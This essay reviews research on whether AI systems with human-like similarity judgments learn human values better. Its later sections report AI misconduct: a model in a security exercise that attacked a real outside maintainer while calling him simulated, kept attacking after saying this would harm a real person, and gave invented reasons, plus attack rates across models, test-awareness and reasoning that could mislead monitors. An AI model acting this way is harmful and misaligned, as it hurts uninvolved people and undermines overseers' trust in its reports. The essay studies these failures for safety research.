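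The theory and the data match less closely than they appear to. The theory puts the bottom of the U at 50% agreement, where a person's answers give the model no information, but the statistical test put it at the average alignment of the 491 models, which need not be 50%. The theory can explain the success of the least aligned models only if they disagree with people on most comparisons, not if their representations are merely unrelated to people's. These models may instead have had other strengths. All the models from one family, BEiT, combined very low alignment with good few-shot learning, so their design or training may have produced both.

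The U-shape was also weaker for small grey pictures of clothing than for everyday photographs, and weaker still for handwritten digits. Sucholutsky and Griffiths expect human representations to be of little use for problems such as protein folding, where a model should reflect the physical forces involved.

AligNet gives a better test of cause and effect, because its designers changed a model's alignment instead of comparing models that differed in many ways. Its students moved from low or moderate alignment to high alignment, and most learned better from one example, as the theory predicts. When the researchers instead trained students directly on the THINGS choices, one-shot accuracy was usually lower than the original model's. The simpler explanation is overfitting, because the researchers found that these students had learned the peculiarities of their training data, which contained only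 1,854 pictures. A partial move into the middle of the U could also lower accuracy.

The comparison between the two AligNet teachers is harder to reconcile with a large effect of human agreement on learning. Students of the fitted teacher agreed with people far more than students of the ordinary teacher, but they were only slightly better at one-shot learning. So most of the advantage in one-shot learning came from something other than closer agreement with people.

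## Whether shared concepts make human values easier to learn

A system that learns what people value has to generalize from one action to others, just as a network that learns a new breed of dog from one picture has to determine which other pictures show the same breed. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) give the example of a household robot that is told off for stealing sweets. Its owner would like it to avoid everything else that people consider similarly harmful, without having to try each act first. They tested whether learners that judge similarity more as people do also learn people's values faster and with fewer harmful mistakes.

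### Why similarity matters

In their theory, the learner predicts how people would score a new act from the scores of acts it has already tried, using a method called Gaussian process regression. If there are two known acts and the new one is equally similar to both, the formula is

predicted score = c_new × (y₁ + y₂) / (v + c_known)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the known scores. The covariance c_new is how strongly the learner expects the new act's score to vary with each known score, and c_known is the covariance between the two known scores. The variance v is the covariance of an act's score with itself. The learner takes both covariances and the variance from its similarity judgments.

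Suppose two known acts each score −3, the worst on a scale from −3 to 3, with v = 1 and c_known = 0.5. If the new act has a covariance of 0.7 with both, the learner predicts 0.7 × (−6) / 1.5 = −2.8. A learner that treats the new act as less similar to them, with a covariance of 0.2, predicts −0.8. Both learners have had the same feedback, but the second predicts that a seriously harmful act is only mildly bad. A learner that treated the new act as unrelated to the known ones would predict 0, which is neutral.

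The known acts' similarity to each other matters less. If the first learner used 0.8 for c_known instead of 0.5, its prediction would change from −2.8 to −2.3. An equally large error in c_new, using 0.4 instead of 0.1, would change the prediction to −1.6. Wynn and colleagues reach the same conclusion for any number of acts, under some simplifying assumptions.

They first tested the theory in more than 2,300 simulations with invented scores. They built the correct similarity table from the scores, so that equally moral acts counted as most alike, and corrupted it by replacing some scores with random ones. A run ended when the learner had chosen the best available act five times in a row. Learners with more accurate tables finished in fewer steps (correlations of −0.61 to −0.74 for three types of learner) and made fewer immoral choices (−0.70 to −0.80). Those with very inaccurate tables did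 worse than a learner that ignored similarity.

Only the simulations in the study directly measured how fast the learners reached the right answer, and these simulations probably exaggerate the benefit, because the correct table already showed which acts were equally good.

### Learning from people's moral ratings

For the main experiment, Wynn and colleagues adapted 50 short descriptions of acts from a collection of questions about justice. The acts included stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay a taxi driver and buying a cup of coffee. Twenty people rated how ethical each act was, from 0 to 100. Other participants rated the similarity of all 1,225 pairs, with at least 20 ratings for each pair.

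Each learner used a similarity table from one of 20 language models. It could learn which acts people rated highly but could not change the table. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of 10 acts drawn at random from a set of 25 and received a reward close to the act's average human rating. It usually chose the act it expected to be best, but sometimes tried one whose reward was uncertain. Any act rated below 50 counted as a bad choice. After the last step, the researchers stopped the learning and tested the learner on the other 25 acts.

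None of the 20 tables matched people closely. Their correlations with the human similarity ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, and GPT-4's was the highest. Even so, learners with more human-like tables did better on the new acts, choosing acts with higher average ratings (correlation 0.63) and making fewer bad choices (−0.69).

These correlations strengthened to 0.77 and −0.77 when the researchers measured agreement only on pairs of one familiar and one new act. They weakened to 0.50 and −0.49 for agreement on pairs of familiar acts. The formula predicts this, since c_new matters more than c_known.

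The results during learning were less clear. Learners with more human-like tables again chose acts with higher average ratings (0.36), but they also made slightly more bad choices (0.14). Wynn and colleagues say the extra bad choices were acts rated just under 50, and these learners chose far fewer acts rated close to 0. If so, they did less serious harm, and counting bad choices is a poor way to measure safety.

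The researchers repeated the experiment with ratings of nine other qualities. The table shows how strongly agreement with human similarity ratings correlated with each result.

| Quality rated | Bad choices while learning | Bad choices on new acts | Average rating on new acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.14 | −0.69 | 0.63 |
| Social status | −0.19 | −0.66 | 0.55 |
| Popularity | −0.20 | −0.58 | 0.45 |
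| Compassion | 0.13 | −0.56 | 0.53 |
| Loyalty | 0.10 | −0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrity | 0.22 | −0.51 | 0.61 |
| Fairness | −0.18 | −0.34 | 0.35 |
| Honesty | −0.12 | −0.29 | 0.41 |
| Enjoyability | −0.15 | −0.22 | 0.23 |
| Difficulty | −0.17 | 0.22 | −0.24 |

On new acts, a more human-like table helped with every quality except difficulty. Wynn and colleagues report no significant effect for difficulty and suggest that this is because people differ too much in what they find hard. But they count the correlations for enjoyability as significant, and those for difficulty are about as strong, with the opposite sign. So a more human-like table may have made difficulty harder to learn.

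The smaller correlations are also less certain than they appear, because the significance tests seem to treat the 100 runs with each table as independent evidence, although there were only 20 tables.

### What a perfect match would achieve

Wynn and colleagues also gave some learners the human similarity table itself. They compared these learners with others whose table was based only on description length, so two acts counted as similar if their descriptions had the same number of characters. The next table shows the average number of bad choices out of 1,000.

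| What the learner was rewarded for | Human table | Length table |
|---|---|---|
| Morality, while learning | 38 | 594 |
| Morality, new acts | 18 | 438 |
| Fairness, new acts | 3 | 430 |
| Compassion, new acts | 410 | 562 |
| Long descriptions, while learning | 72 | 31 |

The human table was less useful than the length table when the researchers rewarded learners for choosing acts with long descriptions (last row), so it isn't better for every purpose.

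The compassion result shows that a learner can match people's similarity ratings perfectly and still make many mistakes. One reason may be that people rated only the overall similarity of each pair of acts. For example, one act is refusing to hike with a friend because he has pulled a muscle, and another is refusing to play golf with your wife because she forgot to buy chips. Both are refusals to go out with someone, but only the first is considerate. To learn about compassion, a learner would need to change its attention weights, which a fixed table of similarity ratings does not allow.

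Comparing 20 language models cannot by itself show that human-like similarities cause better learning, because the models differ in other ways. Wynn and colleagues therefore also adjusted each model's table of similarities gradually towards the human one, and every model's results improved on every measure. This is good evidence that human-like similarities improve learning, at least for these simple learners.

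It is less clear how much this matters for current AI systems. The learners had frozen representations and only 50 acts to consider, and the ratings were averages from English-speaking internet users in the United States. Nine language models, including GPT-4o, also did the task directly, choosing each act after seeing earlier choices and rewards. Most averaged fewer than one bad choice per run, and the worst averaged 2.9. Agreement with human similarity ratings made little difference (a correlation of −0.16 with bad choices), because there were so few mistakes to prevent.

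Newer models are far more capable than those nine and hardly need help to learn that stealing is wrong. Judging similarity as humans do could still help them learn what a particular person wants, or how people would judge an unfamiliar situation, but this experiment tested neither.

### When training on one value changes others

More recent evidence suggests that language models also generalize from one value to another according to how similar their own representations of the two are. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four open models on one value at a time and measured the effect on other values. They took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes how it wants Claude to behave. The main comparison covered training on 49 of these.

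They tested the models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommended different actions. If a is how closely a model's choices followed a given value before training, from 0 to 1, and a′ is the same afterwards, the effect is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ is at least a, and (a′ − a) / a otherwise

For example, suppose researchers train a model on kindness and its honesty score rises from 0.6 to 0.8. That closes half the gap to the maximum score of 1, so G = 0.5. If the score instead falls to 0.3, the model has lost half its original score, so G = −0.5.

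Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects before training. One method takes the average difference between a model's internal activity for answers that support a value and its activity for answers that oppose it. The result is a list of numbers that represents the value, and the cosine similarity of two lists measures how similarly the model represents the two values. The best methods that used internal activity reached a correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, out of a possible maximum of about 0.89. The similarity of the values' written descriptions reached only 0.05.

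So two values that sound alike may be far apart for the model, and two that sound different may be close. This can have unexpected and unwelcome results. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

The study supports the idea behind Wynn and colleagues' formula, that what a learner generalizes depends on what the learner itself represents as similar. But the study compared the models' representations with the effects of training, not with human judgments, so it can't show whether more human-like representations of values would prevent unwanted effects.

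### Having a concept and acting on it

The learners in the moral-rating experiment had only one goal, which was to get high ratings. An AI system that works on tasks also gets rewarded for completing them. Suppose it chooses the action with the highest total of

task reward + w × predicted moral score

where w is the weight it gives to morality. A harmful shortcut earns a task reward of 10, and giving up earns 0 on both counts. With the predictions from the earlier example, the learner that expects a moral score of −2.8 gives up if w is more than 3.6. The learner that expects −0.8 gives up only if w is more than 12.5. If w is 5, the more human-like similarities prevent the harm. If w is 2, both learners take the shortcut, and the first does so despite predicting correctly how wrong people would think it.

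This is the main objection to relying on shared concepts. Kaj Sotala accepted that stating a system's goals in shared concepts is only part of a solution. In the example, somebody still has to make w large enough. Inferring a person's values from their construal, as Rane and colleagues do, has the same limit, because it doesn't make the system act on those values.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on an exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

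In the worst case, the model tried to attack a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test, while stating that the maintainer was part of the simulation. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

### Replaying the incident

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. During long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications. These stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was using the real internet.

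From each edited summary, they had the model either continue its task or answer direct questions about the maintainer. A simulator produced the responses to the model's actions, so nothing it did in the replay reached the internet.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the exercise, but the clarifications did not reduce how often it attacked. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. A model that used its concept of a real person to decide whom it may attack should have stopped without that instruction.

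Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on the question, though. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

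One explanation is that the models had the concept of harm but did not apply it during the task. When a model attacked, its written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11–57% of runs, depending on the model, whereas a direct question about harm raises the subject for it. Similarly, language models are good at rating how strongly a word is linked to emotion but seldom mention feelings unprompted. The model's construal of the task may also have left out the maintainer's interests, much as planning a route through a maze can leave out obstacles that don't affect the route.

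The models also misclassified the maintainer. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. For example, it cited the maintainer's public mention of using AI coding tools, as many real programmers do. It sometimes cited the 2026 date, although Anthropic had released the model that June. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

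They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish their tasks. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they lack information about how the developers trained the models. If they are right, a model's goals can lead it to put a person in the wrong category even if it understands both categories.

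A defender of concept alignment could reply that Mythos 5 never shared the human concept of a person, since matching answers are only weak evidence of matching representations. But if sharing the concept requires treating people well, the claim that shared concepts lead to good behaviour becomes true by definition. The claim would then no longer help designers, because they could not tell whether a system had the concept until they saw how it acted.

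The incident shows that a model can correctly say that an action would harm someone and still take it. It does not show that shared concepts are useless, because nobody measured how human-like the model's representations were or compared it with an otherwise identical model whose concepts were less human-like. In the example with w, better concepts still prevent harm when the weight on morality is moderate.

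### Whether other models would do the same

The replay covered one incident, so Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated security exercises. The table shows how often each model attempted the final stage of an attack on an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

| Model | Attempted the final stage | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
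| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 might attack if it met fewer obstacles. So a model's reasons matter as much as its rate, although its written reasoning may not reflect what determined its choice.

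The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, possibly because Anthropic had improved their values. But they also suspected far more often that the exercise was a test of their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the responses to its actions were fabricated. All the exercises involved cybersecurity, so the rates may not apply to other kinds of task.

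People who supervise AI systems would benefit from seeing when a model has misclassified someone. In the 2015 discussion of Sotala's post, Jacob Cannell proposed connecting a system's internal states to a language network that would record its train of thought in a text file. Sotala replied that the language network would need constant retraining as the system's concepts changed, and that nobody would have reliable examples to retrain it with.

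Many current models write out their reasoning, and Järviniemi and colleagues say this was crucial to understanding the incident. But written reasoning can also mislead readers when its justifications are bad. After a similar incident of its own, Anthropic concluded that its automated monitor would probably have missed the problem because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.
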